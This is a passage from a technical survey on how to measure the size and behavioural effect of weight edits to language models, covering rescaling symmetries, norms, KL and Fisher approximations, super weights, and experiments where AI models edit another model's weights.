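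Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made the original argument of this kind in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They studied networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two successive layers in such a network, then the weights $(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha)$ compute the same function for any positive $\alpha$. Many researchers believed that a trained network generalises better when it sits in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect its error. Dinh and colleagues showed that every such network has equivalents in arbitrarily sharp regions, so flatness by the usual definitions cannot by itself explain generalisation. Their argument was about flatness, but the size of an edit also depends on distances between weights.

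Recent language models have the same freedom in several places. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists three pairs of matrices that can trade scale without changing the model's function: the up and down matrices of a gated MLP, the query and key matrices, and the value and output matrices. The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way because SiLU of ten times a number is not ten times SiLU of that number (*Dead-Direction Conditioners*, 2026). Each neuron in an MLP can have its own factor. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule that any invertible diagonal matrix can scale the up weights if its inverse scales the down weights.

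An edit can have a large norm without changing behaviour. A rescaling that preserves the layer's function can multiply all the up weights by 10, which changes them by nine times their original norm. Reordering the layer's neurons also preserves the function, yet the difference between the old and new matrices would typically have a relative norm of about 1.4.

How much this ambiguity matters in practice depends on the model's history. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) audited eight public models and found that balancing their paired matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Rescaling by these factors would change a norm by at most 20%. But some tools that compress models to fewer bits per weight deliberately rescale pairs of matrices, and someone who edits the downloaded model may not know this.

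The same paper shows that rescaling can also mislead people about where to edit. Kim rescaled the attention heads of a small film-review classifier without changing its predictions, then removed 22 heads from each version based on the size of their gradients. Four of the 22 differed between the versions. One pruned model had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

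If two edits change the same weights of the same neuron, rescaling does not affect which has the larger norm, because it multiplies both norms by the same factor. The order can change when the edits are in different places, such as an up row and a down column, or two different neurons. Comparisons between edits of different scope nearly always involve edits in different places.

### Which measures repair this

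Relative norms help, but only if the ratio is taken for each matrix separately. If someone multiplies a whole up matrix by 10 and divides the down matrix by 10, a change to the down matrix shrinks along with the matrix, so the ratio for that matrix stays the same, but the ratio for the whole model changes. If both matrices start with a norm of 80 and the edit to the down matrix has a norm of 1, the edit is 0.9% of the pair's combined norm before the rescaling and about 0.0125% after it, because the enlarged up matrix dominates the total.

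Dividing the norm of the change by the norm of its matrix also fails if neurons are rescaled by different factors. Rescaling one neuron by 10 makes an edit to its down column ten times smaller but hardly affects the norm of the matrix, which has thousands of other columns, so the ratio falls about tenfold. Dividing by the norm of the neuron's own column avoids this, because the column shrinks by the same factor as the edit.

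Relative norms also account for a kind of rescaling that needs no compensation in a neighbouring layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that one can multiply the layers before a batch normalisation step by any constant without changing the result, because the step removes the constant. Most recent language models normalise the residual stream before every block, so doubling the input embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream leaves the outputs practically unchanged if the output layer doesn't share weights with the input embeddings. This doubles the norm of any edit to those matrices but leaves its relative norm the same.

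Another remedy is to balance each pair of matrices before measuring. Kim's *Trajectory* paper proves that exactly one rescaling gives both matrices in a pair the same Frobenius norm, and that it can be reached from any starting point. This rescaling divides the first matrix by $\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert_F/\lVert B\rVert_F}$ and multiplies the second by the same number. If the original and edited models are balanced separately before subtracting, an edit that only rescales a pair has a norm of zero, as it should. Its relative norm without balancing would still be large.

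Balancing does not remove every ambiguity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that a measure can be immune to rescaling and still depend on other changes of parameters. In an attention head, one can multiply the value weights by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse without changing what the head computes. If that matrix is a rotation, norms based on singular values, including the Frobenius norm, stay the same, but the L1 norm and the largest entry do not. Measuring the change in the product of the value and output weights is a more thorough solution, for the same reason that one measures $BA$ rather than $B$ and $A$.

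Weighting the norm by a layer's activations removes the problem for a neuron's down column, because the neuron's activation grows by the same factor by which the column shrinks, but it does not remove the problem for the neuron's up row. Measures of the model's outputs avoid the problem entirely, because equivalent models have the same outputs.

### Training settings also set the norm

When an edit comes from training, its norm depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on what the model learned. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so a weight that always moves in the same direction travels 0.003 over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. A weight that moves up and down at random ends up only about 0.0001 from its starting value. If every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moved in the same direction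 at each step, the Frobenius norm of the change would be about 12, compared with about 0.4 if every weight moved at random. Doubling the learning rate would double both norms, even if the model learned nothing more.

With plain gradient descent, rescaling the model changes the norm of the update. Multiplying a matrix by 10 makes its gradient, and therefore its step, ten times smaller. With Adam, the step stays about the same size, but its effect changes. Kim gives a toy example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product is the output that training tries to reduce. The starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first Adam step takes 0.01 off each weight. The output falls to 0.98 from the first starting point and to 0.90 from the second, so the second edit has five times the effect of the first with the same norm.

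The mismatch can build up over a longer run. Kim paused the training of a language model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaled its paired matrices and resumed. The rescaling barely affected the loss at the restart, but by the end of training the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 3.78 points higher than that of a model trained without the rescaling. Rebalancing the pairs periodically during training reduced the gap to less than 0.02.

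## How a weight change alters outputs and behaviour

A norm measures $\Delta W$ alone, but a weight affects behaviour only by multiplying an input. The effect of the same change can therefore range from large to negligible, depending on which weights it is applied to.

### Two weights moved by the same amount

Suppose a tiny model answers yes or no. It multiplies two inputs, 10 and 0.1, by two weights and adds the products to get a score $z$. The probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $z$ is the log-odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Initially, $z = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.1 and the probability to 0.525, while raising the second weight by the same amount raises $z$ by only 0.001 and the probability to 0.50025.

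KL divergence expresses such a difference as one number. If the original model gives the possible outputs probabilities $p_i$ and the edited model gives them $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For a small change to a yes/no output, it is approximately $\tfrac12 p(1-p)(\Delta z)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $\Delta z$ is the shift in score. This gives 0.00125 nats for the first weight and 0.000000125 for the second. The two edits have the same parameter count and norm, but their KL values differ by a factor of 10,000 because one input is 100 times larger than the other and KL grows with the square of the shift in score.

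### At the edited matrix

In a real layer the input $x$ is different for every token, so one has to average over a sample of text. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each input, and its other entries hold the mean products of pairs of inputs. The average squared length of the correction is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top),$$

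and its square root is the activation-weighted norm. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on storing weights in fewer bits, notes that if $\Sigma$ is diagonal, the trace is just the sum of the squared changes, each multiplied by the mean square of the input it meets. In the example above, the two traces are 0.01 and 0.000001.

The off-diagonal entries matter when inputs rise and fall together, because changes to the weights on those inputs can then cancel. In the example, raising the first weight by 0.01 and lowering the second by 1 changes the score by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, although the norm of this edit is about 100 times that of the first change alone.

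The activation-weighted norm also depends on the text used to estimate $\Sigma$. If a new prompt made the second input 50 instead of 0.1, the change of 0.01 to the second weight would move the score by 0.5, five times as far as the same change to the first. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) similarly proves that, for a layer with two inputs, choosing the rounded weights with the smallest error on the sample text can increase the error on a new input. For the same reason, an edit that responds only to a rare phrase would have a tiny activation-weighted norm on ordinary text.

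A change to a neuron's up row has almost no effect on tokens where the gate score is strongly negative, because the neuron is almost switched off. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing a text classifier's mistakes, accounts for an activation function by multiplying $\Delta W x$ by the function's slope at the current input. This works only for small changes, since a large one can move a neuron to a part of the curve with a different slope.

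### Through the later layers

The correction is then added to the residual stream, which every later block rescales before use. Those blocks depend on the stream's direction far more than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. A correction that points along the stream mostly lengthens it, so it has little effect on those blocks. A correction at an angle turns the stream, but it turns a long stream less than a short one. For example, a correction of length 1 can turn a stream of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees.

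An edit that strengthens one layer's output might also lose some of its effect at the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition varied with it. The response also depended on direction, with the next layer removing some directions one for one and reinforcing a smaller set.

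*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and followed it through the model. The vector's component along its original direction shrank exponentially over the later layers. This is evidence of damping, but it doesn't prove the effect disappeared, because later layers may have converted it into a change in another direction.

Edits that cover many layers can build up instead. If earlier edits have already shifted a layer's input by $\Delta x$, its output changes by

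$$\Delta W x + W\Delta x + \Delta W\Delta x.$$

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) measured these terms in a representative layer of a model trained with RL. Most of the change came from $W\Delta x$, the unedited weights acting on an input that earlier layers had shifted. Activation-weighted norms computed on the original inputs omit this term. Sehanobish and Lovering saw a similar build-up across layers in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The adapter entries they chose to train were mostly in the first five layers, but the token predictions decoded from the residual stream changed most in the later layers.

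*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested a more drastic change, replacing the weights of a 30-layer model with values predicted by regression. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 16%, and replacing nine or more raised it above 100,000. The prediction errors were larger than the paper implies when it attributes this rise to small errors that compound with depth. Even the best-predicted matrices, the MLP gates, had an average $R^2$ of 0.91, which leaves an error of about 30% of the weights' standard deviation. That is nearly 300 times the relative change in the MLP weights of Verma's full fine-tune. The predictions for the attention output matrices were almost worthless, with an average $R^2$ of 0.08.

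Two shifts in the activations can be the same size but do very different amounts of damage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared rounding activations to three bits with adding random noise of the same size. Models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern after rounding, and 68% after noise. Keeping the size of every rounding error but randomising its sign gave the same result as noise, so the damage came from how the errors lined up with the activations.

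*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) approximates the change in an output from a small edit $\Delta W$ to one matrix as $g^\top \Delta W h$, where $h$ is the input to the edited layer and $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to what that layer produces. If the edit has rank one, $\Delta W = ba^\top$, the product becomes $(g\cdot b)(a\cdot h)$. The first factor measures how strongly the later layers respond to $b$, and the second measures how much the input lines up with $a$. If either factor is zero, the edit has no first-order effect, however large its norm.

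### From scores to probabilities

If an edit changes the final token scores by $\Delta z$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\Delta z,$$

a formula that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives for small shifts. It equals half the variance of the score changes when each token counts in proportion to its original probability. Adding the same amount to every score therefore has no effect, and raising the score of a one-in-a-million token has almost none.

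A change in the score also has less effect on the output probabilities when the model is already confident. In the yes/no example, a shift of 0.1 in the score produces a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.00005 nats at 0.99.

### One formula for the whole model

If $\Delta\theta$ is the list of all the weight changes in an edit, then for small edits

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

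Here $F$ is the Fisher information, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average is over prompts $x$ and tokens $y$ generated by the original model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation for language models. KL is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at a minimum at the unedited weights and the first-order term vanishes. The leading term is therefore second-order, and the matrix of second derivatives at the unedited weights is $F$.

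Computing the Fisher matrix requires tokens sampled from the model itself. Many methods use tokens from a fixed dataset instead, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

In the two-weight example, $F = p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, or

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.0025\end{pmatrix},$$

and the two diagonal entries give the two KL values. For a model with a billion weights, $F$ would have a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. One can still estimate the KL of a particular edit, because $\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$ is the mean square of $\nabla\log p\cdot\Delta\theta$, which needs only one gradient at a time. Researchers who want something cheaper add assumptions:

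| Estimate of KL | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$ | None beyond a small change |
| $\tfrac12\sum \mathrm{tr}(G\,\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top)$ | Edits to different matrices don't interact; inputs and output gradients are independent |
| $\sum c\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top)$ | The model is equally sensitive to every direction of a layer's output |
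| $\sum c\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$ | Inputs are also equally strong in every direction |

The sums run over matrices, $G$ is the second-moment matrix of the gradients at a matrix's output, and $c$ is a different constant for each matrix. *OptRot* (2025) uses these steps to get from KL to the errors of single layers and warns that the result can be inaccurate. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) reaches the last row another way, by ignoring the off-diagonal entries of $F$ and then using one average value for each matrix. The squared Frobenius norm therefore gives a very rough estimate of KL, and only if each matrix has its own constant.

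### When the approximation fails

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) tested the formula on five models by rounding their weights to 8 or 4 bits. They mostly used its diagonal form, which ignores the interactions between weights. They also applied only a fraction of the rounding error to see where the formula stopped working, since it predicts that halving a change cuts its KL to a quarter.

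On Qwen3-8B, the ratio of measured to predicted KL stayed almost constant as the applied error grew from one eighth to full size. On OLMo-2-7B with 4-bit weights, the ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.35 over the same range because higher-order terms had become important. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B had the larger KL, so a large KL did not predict where these terms would matter. In the yes/no example, the formula overestimates the KL, predicting 3.13 nats when moving the first weight by 0.5 gives a true value of 1.81.

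Ignoring interactions caused a bigger error. On Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights, the measured KL was more than five times the prediction, and using only a quarter of the rounding error barely helped. Lu and Ni traced nearly all of the gap to the down matrix of the last layer, and about 90% of that to two of its 25,600 columns, which are the output weights of two neurons. The rounding errors in those columns happened to line up with the gradient, so their effects added instead of partly cancelling. Rounding the matrix's weights up or down at random removed the alignment. The diagonal form can also overestimate. It predicts 0.0025 nats for the edit that raises one weight by 0.01 and lowers the other by 1, although that edit leaves the outputs unchanged.

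Qwen3-30B-A3B was the only model where the prediction got worse as the change got smaller. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. A small change can switch a token to a different MLP, and the output then jumps. With 8-bit weights the measured KL was 4 times the prediction for the full rounding error and 27 times for a quarter of it. (Lu and Ni treat this as an observation, because the control for their planned test failed.)

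$F$ is also hard to estimate accurately. On Qwen3-8B, 5% of the sampled texts contributed up to 24% of the predicted KL, so the average depended heavily on which texts were sampled. In one set of samples, computing gradients in bf16 produced fourfold errors, all because of a few texts. The formula was much better at ranking edits on the same texts than at predicting the absolute size of the KL.

All of this evidence comes from rounding, whose errors are usually close to random. Training moves weights along gradients, so the alignment that was rare and accidental in Qwen3-32B should be common in trained edits. This makes the diagonal form riskier for an adapter than these results suggest.

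### From probabilities to an answer

When a model samples its tokens, a small change in probability makes a small change in how often each token appears. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its choice changes only if a rival's score rises, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition exactly. If the log-odds of "yes" are −0.1, moving the first weight in the example by 0.02 raises them to 0.1. Sampling would then produce "yes" 52.5% of the time instead of 47.5%, but greedy decoding would switch from always "no" to always "yes". This sudden switch can look like a threshold inside the model even though the probability changed smoothly.

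Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the top token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Each copy and its original read the same text, so an early difference could not cause later ones. The share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, up to about 0.25 nats per token, because a shift in scores moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size but raises KL in proportion to its square. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. A KL of 0.01 nats corresponded to between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens changing, depending on the model and the text.

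In free generation, as Koltcov and colleagues noted, one changed token can alter all the text after it. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) shows that rounding differences can be enough to cause this. It compared a model that processed one token per pass with the same model checking four at a time, a shortcut that changes only the rounding. The greedy outputs differed on 32% of 150 prompts after 64 tokens and on 60% after 128. A chance of about 0.7% of diverging at each token would be enough to produce the 60% figure.

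A change in a response's wording doesn't always change its answer. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers suppressed one word of each maths question in the memory of Qwen-3.5-4B. The substance of the reasoning changed in 29% of responses, and the final answer changed in 23%. Answers went from wrong to right in 13.5% of responses and from right to wrong in 4.6%, so accuracy rose by only about 9 points.

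Edits that disturb a model's outputs by the same amount can have very different effects on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that gave the same KL divergence (0.10 nats on grade-school maths problems) and changed nearly the same share of tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which selects weights using both their size and the size of their inputs, raised it by 4.8 points.

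### Measures of behaviour

With $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $q$ for the edited model's, the usual measures are these:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum p\log(p/q)$, averaged over tokens and prompts |
| Reverse KL | $\sum q\log(q/p)$, averaged over tokens and prompts |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$, averaged over tokens and prompts |
| Top-token overlap | Tokens on both models' top-25 lists, divided by tokens on either list |
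| Log-odds shift | Change in $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for one chosen answer |
| Success rate | Share of test prompts on which the model does what the editor wanted |
| Loss on unrelated tasks | Fall in other benchmark scores, or rise in prediction error on ordinary text |
| Breadth | Success rate on kinds of prompt that the edit was not trained or tuned on |

The two directions of KL are nearly equal for very small edits but differ for larger ones. If an edit raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 50%, and there is only one alternative, forward KL is 0.64 nats and reverse KL is 1.61 nats. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 1%, the two values swap. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to a planted behaviour, and forward KL to a removed one.

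The choice of prompts can matter even more than the direction. An edit that causes a KL of 2 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and none elsewhere, has an average KL of 0.002 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forward KL on prompts from the newly trained task and use it to predict forgetting. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model has drifted on prompts from its earlier tasks. The KL penalty in GRPO does not cover these prompts. They prove that the average reward on an earlier task, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most $\sqrt{H\cdot\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $H$ is the maximum answer length and KL is the average per token on that task. This guarantee is weak, because a KL of 0.001 still allows a change of 36 percentage points when answers are 256 tokens long.

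KL also has a noise floor. Lu and Ni ran Qwen3-8B with unchanged weights on different versions of the low-level software and measured a KL of about 0.2 nats per 768-token text, or 0.0003 per token. An edit with a smaller KL would be hard to detect unless the original and edited models ran on identical software.

Total variation is easier to interpret than KL. In Felicio's tests, it was close to the share of tokens whose top choice changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, KL gave the smaller value to the one with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation. Within one model and one text, both measures almost always ranked the pair correctly. Felicio did not test adapters or fine-tuned models and cautions against assuming that the pattern holds for them.

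Top-token overlap ignores the probabilities. If two models share 20 of their top 25 tokens, they share 20 of the 30 distinct tokens, so the overlap is 67% whether the unshared tokens had a probability of 10% or 0.001%. Sehanobish and Lovering used this measure to compare adapters trained with GRPO. When they trained a random subset of the adapter's entries, the overlap with the original model hardly changed. The weights had still moved about as far as in adapters that did change the overlap. They got similar results with KL.

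A success rate can hide large changes near 0% and 100%. Raising the probability of a behaviour from 0.01% to 1% shifts its log-odds by 4.6, the same shift as going from 50% to 99%. But a tester who sampled 100 answers at the new rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour. Log-odds show the shift, but the tester needs the model's probabilities to compute them, because a count of zero successes gives no usable estimate. Greedy decoding hides even larger changes because it always picks the most likely token. If the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", an edit that raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 49% on every prompt would leave the success rate at zero.

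To measure side effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one task and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Prediction error on ordinary text, measured as perplexity, takes less work to measure but can miss the loss of a specific ability. In the comparison of rounded activations with noise, when perplexity had risen by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, models kept 96% of their accuracy at continuing patterns but 55% of their accuracy at retrieving information from earlier in the text. Lowering perplexity again doesn't necessarily restore abilities either. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that correcting the bottom half of a 3-bit model's layers did better than the alternative on perplexity but worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

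Testing an edit on new problems shows whether it taught a skill or only fits its training prompts. Sehanobish and Lovering trained Qwen2.5-3B on one set of maths problems and tested it on others. On grade-school problems, an adapter with 50,000 trained entries scored 74.4% and a full adapter scored 73.8%. On a set of 40 competition problems, they scored 35.0% and 32.5%, a difference of one correct answer.

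## Edits that set or remove a few weights

Setting one weight to zero is the smallest edit anyone can make to a model, and it usually does no harm. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could remove 30% to 50% of a language model's weights without retraining it, if they removed the smallest weights first. The super weights that Yu and colleagues found are rare exceptions.

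### Finding and removing super weights

Large language models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest and appear at the same coordinates whatever the input. Yu and colleagues traced these spikes to individual weights with one forward pass. In each layer, they looked for a spike in the inputs to the down-projection matrix and another in its outputs. The weight that connects the two is the likely cause, which they can check by setting it to zero.

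In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on ten models. In five, they removed the weights at the addresses Yu and colleagues had published, and in the other five they removed the two largest weights in the down matrices. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Chosen by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
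|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Spikes | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Spikes | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Spikes | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
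| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and even more in OLMo-7B, yet OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. To get a question right, the model only has to assign the highest probability to the correct one of four given answers, which it can still do when it can no longer write sensible text.

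Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the super-weight effect does not apply to all language models, but their experiment can't establish this because they changed the selection method along with the model. Llama-3-8B collapsed when they removed three weights chosen by spikes, while its successor Llama-3.1-8B was unaffected when they removed two chosen by size. They did not look for spikes in any of the five unaffected models, so those models may have super weights that the search by size missed. The results do show that size is a poor guide to importance. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.20) had no effect, even though they are bigger than the largest in OLMo-1B (about 0.83).

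The study also checked whether one forward pass is enough to find a super weight. Across 1,000 passages, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes every time, and the next most frequent position did so in 63% of passages. The nine positions therefore do not depend on the input.

Removing many weights can do far less damage than removing a few. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent remove neurons from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. After one run removed 31,360 neurons, or about 144.5 million weights, the model solved 79% of a set of second-order differential equations, compared with 81% before. After another run removed 37,632 neurons, only 86 of which the first run had also removed, the model solved 76%.

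### Important weights can be hard to train

Subramanian and colleagues tried training only the few weights that seem to matter most, which they called super weights. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, froze the rest, and made three passes over 2,251 ARC-Easy questions.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Trained parameters | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
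| Top 100 super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top 4,096 super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The top 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the same down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Rank-8 adapter on the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the chosen weights reduced the model to guessing, and OLMo-7B did no better. The results from training weights at random positions rule out two explanations for this failure, that 4,096 weights are too few to train and that the down matrices are the wrong place to train them.

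Subramanian and colleagues argue that the chosen weights failed because each one moved on its own while the rest of its row and column stayed frozen. But the random weights also moved on their own, so this can't be the whole explanation. The size of the inputs probably matters more, since a super weight multiplies an enormous activation. Training took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so Adam could move any weight by roughly 0.04. The random weights could therefore move as far as the super weights, but they mostly multiplied ordinary inputs. In the paper's appendix, Subramanian and colleagues make a related argument, that the loss curves much more sharply at super weights.

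A smaller learning rate might have prevented the collapse. Every run used the same rate, and there are signs that it was too high for these weights. Training the top 4,096 weights together with their neighbours raised the loss from 2.00 to 201.92. Training super weights alone lowered the training loss, but perplexity on other text exploded.

It is also unclear how many of the trained weights were super weights. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers ranked weights by size, but according to its limitations section, they used activation spikes. Only 58 positions produced the largest spikes in the 1,000 passages, so most of the 4,096 trained weights must have been chosen some other way. The experiment therefore shows that training only a model's largest weights can ruin the model, whether or not each of those weights is important.

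The gain from random positions comes from a single run, so it is less certain than the collapse. LoRA scores in the same study varied widely between experiments. On OLMo-1B, the main run scored 66.88%, but ten runs with different random seeds averaged 62.90%. On OLMo-7B, the main run scored 77.3%, but a set of three runs averaged 65.07%, which is below the untrained model's 73.3%. This variation is too small to explain the gap between 64% and 26%, but the improvement from 60.65% to 64.18% needs repeating.

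A weight's importance and its trainability are different properties. Removal tests the effect of setting a weight to zero, while training requires small changes that improve the output without disrupting everything else. The two properties can also differ in an adapter. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions that a LoRA adapter had changed most and trained again, accuracy on OLMo-1B was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing.

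### Language models as weight editors

In weight-space programming, a language model decides which weights to edit and what values to give them. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of another network and had it diagnose a fault and write the repair without using gradients.

Their best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. The editor could study the weights freely but had a budget of 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems. The editor traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream, written by the MLPs of layers 15 and 19, and subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each layer's down matrix. This changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition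 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. With budgets of 10 and 25 passes, the edited models scored only 12.3% and 14.1%.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50, with one run at each budget. But the edits worked differently from the original. None of them removed an internal direction. They all acted on the model's output by doing two things:

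- They multiplied the gain of the final normalisation step, a list of 1,024 numbers, by 0.6 or 0.68. This shrinks all the token scores by the same factor.
- They made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely.

Shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, multiplying the scores by 0.6 is equivalent to using a temperature of 1.0. Shrinking the scores also strengthens a penalty on tokens the model has already used. Kundu tested this part of the edit separately. It raised MATH-500 accuracy to between 20.9% and 22.1%, which was about a third of the full gain. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it accounted for nearly all the gain. A user could have got much of this improvement by changing the sampling settings,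 without editing the weights.

Kundu's results also include an accidental example of how little a parameter count can mean. In the 10-pass run, a software bug stopped the editor from saving changes to the embedding matrix, where the edits to "Wait" would have needed only a few rows. The editor instead suppressed the word by changing eight large matrices in layers 20 to 23. That edit changed 18.5 million weights, about 3,000 times as many as the 6,144 changed by the 50-pass edit, which repaired the same fault.

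Hu, Tang and colleagues ran 16 searches with GPT-6 Astra on Qwen3.5-0.8B and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. They barred changes to the embeddings and the final normalisation, which ruled out the shortcut that Kundu found. Three of the searches were meant to improve the smaller model's mathematics. All three edited the down matrix of layer 23, with very different results.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Location | Changed weights | Gain on MATH-500, points |
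|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 128 down columns, layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Hu, Tang and colleagues, first search | One down column, layer 23 | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second search | Whole down matrix, layer 23 | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Third search | Whole down matrix, layer 23 | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |
| Kundu, 10 passes | Final gain and eight matrices | 18,519,147 | 44.6 |
| 25 passes | Final gain and seven embedding rows | 8,192 | 48.5 |
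| 50 passes | Final gain and five embedding rows | 6,144 | 51.4 |

The formulas for the first two searches also determine the norms of their edits. The first subtracts a vector of length 1 from one column, so its edit has a Frobenius norm of 1. The second spreads a change of norm 0.1 across the matrix. The second edit therefore changed about 1,000 times as many weights, but its norm was a tenth as large and its gain was about a sixth as large. Norm ranks these two edits in the same order as gain, unlike the number of weights changed. However, the edits also point in different directions and respond to different inputs, so norm alone can't explain the difference in gain.

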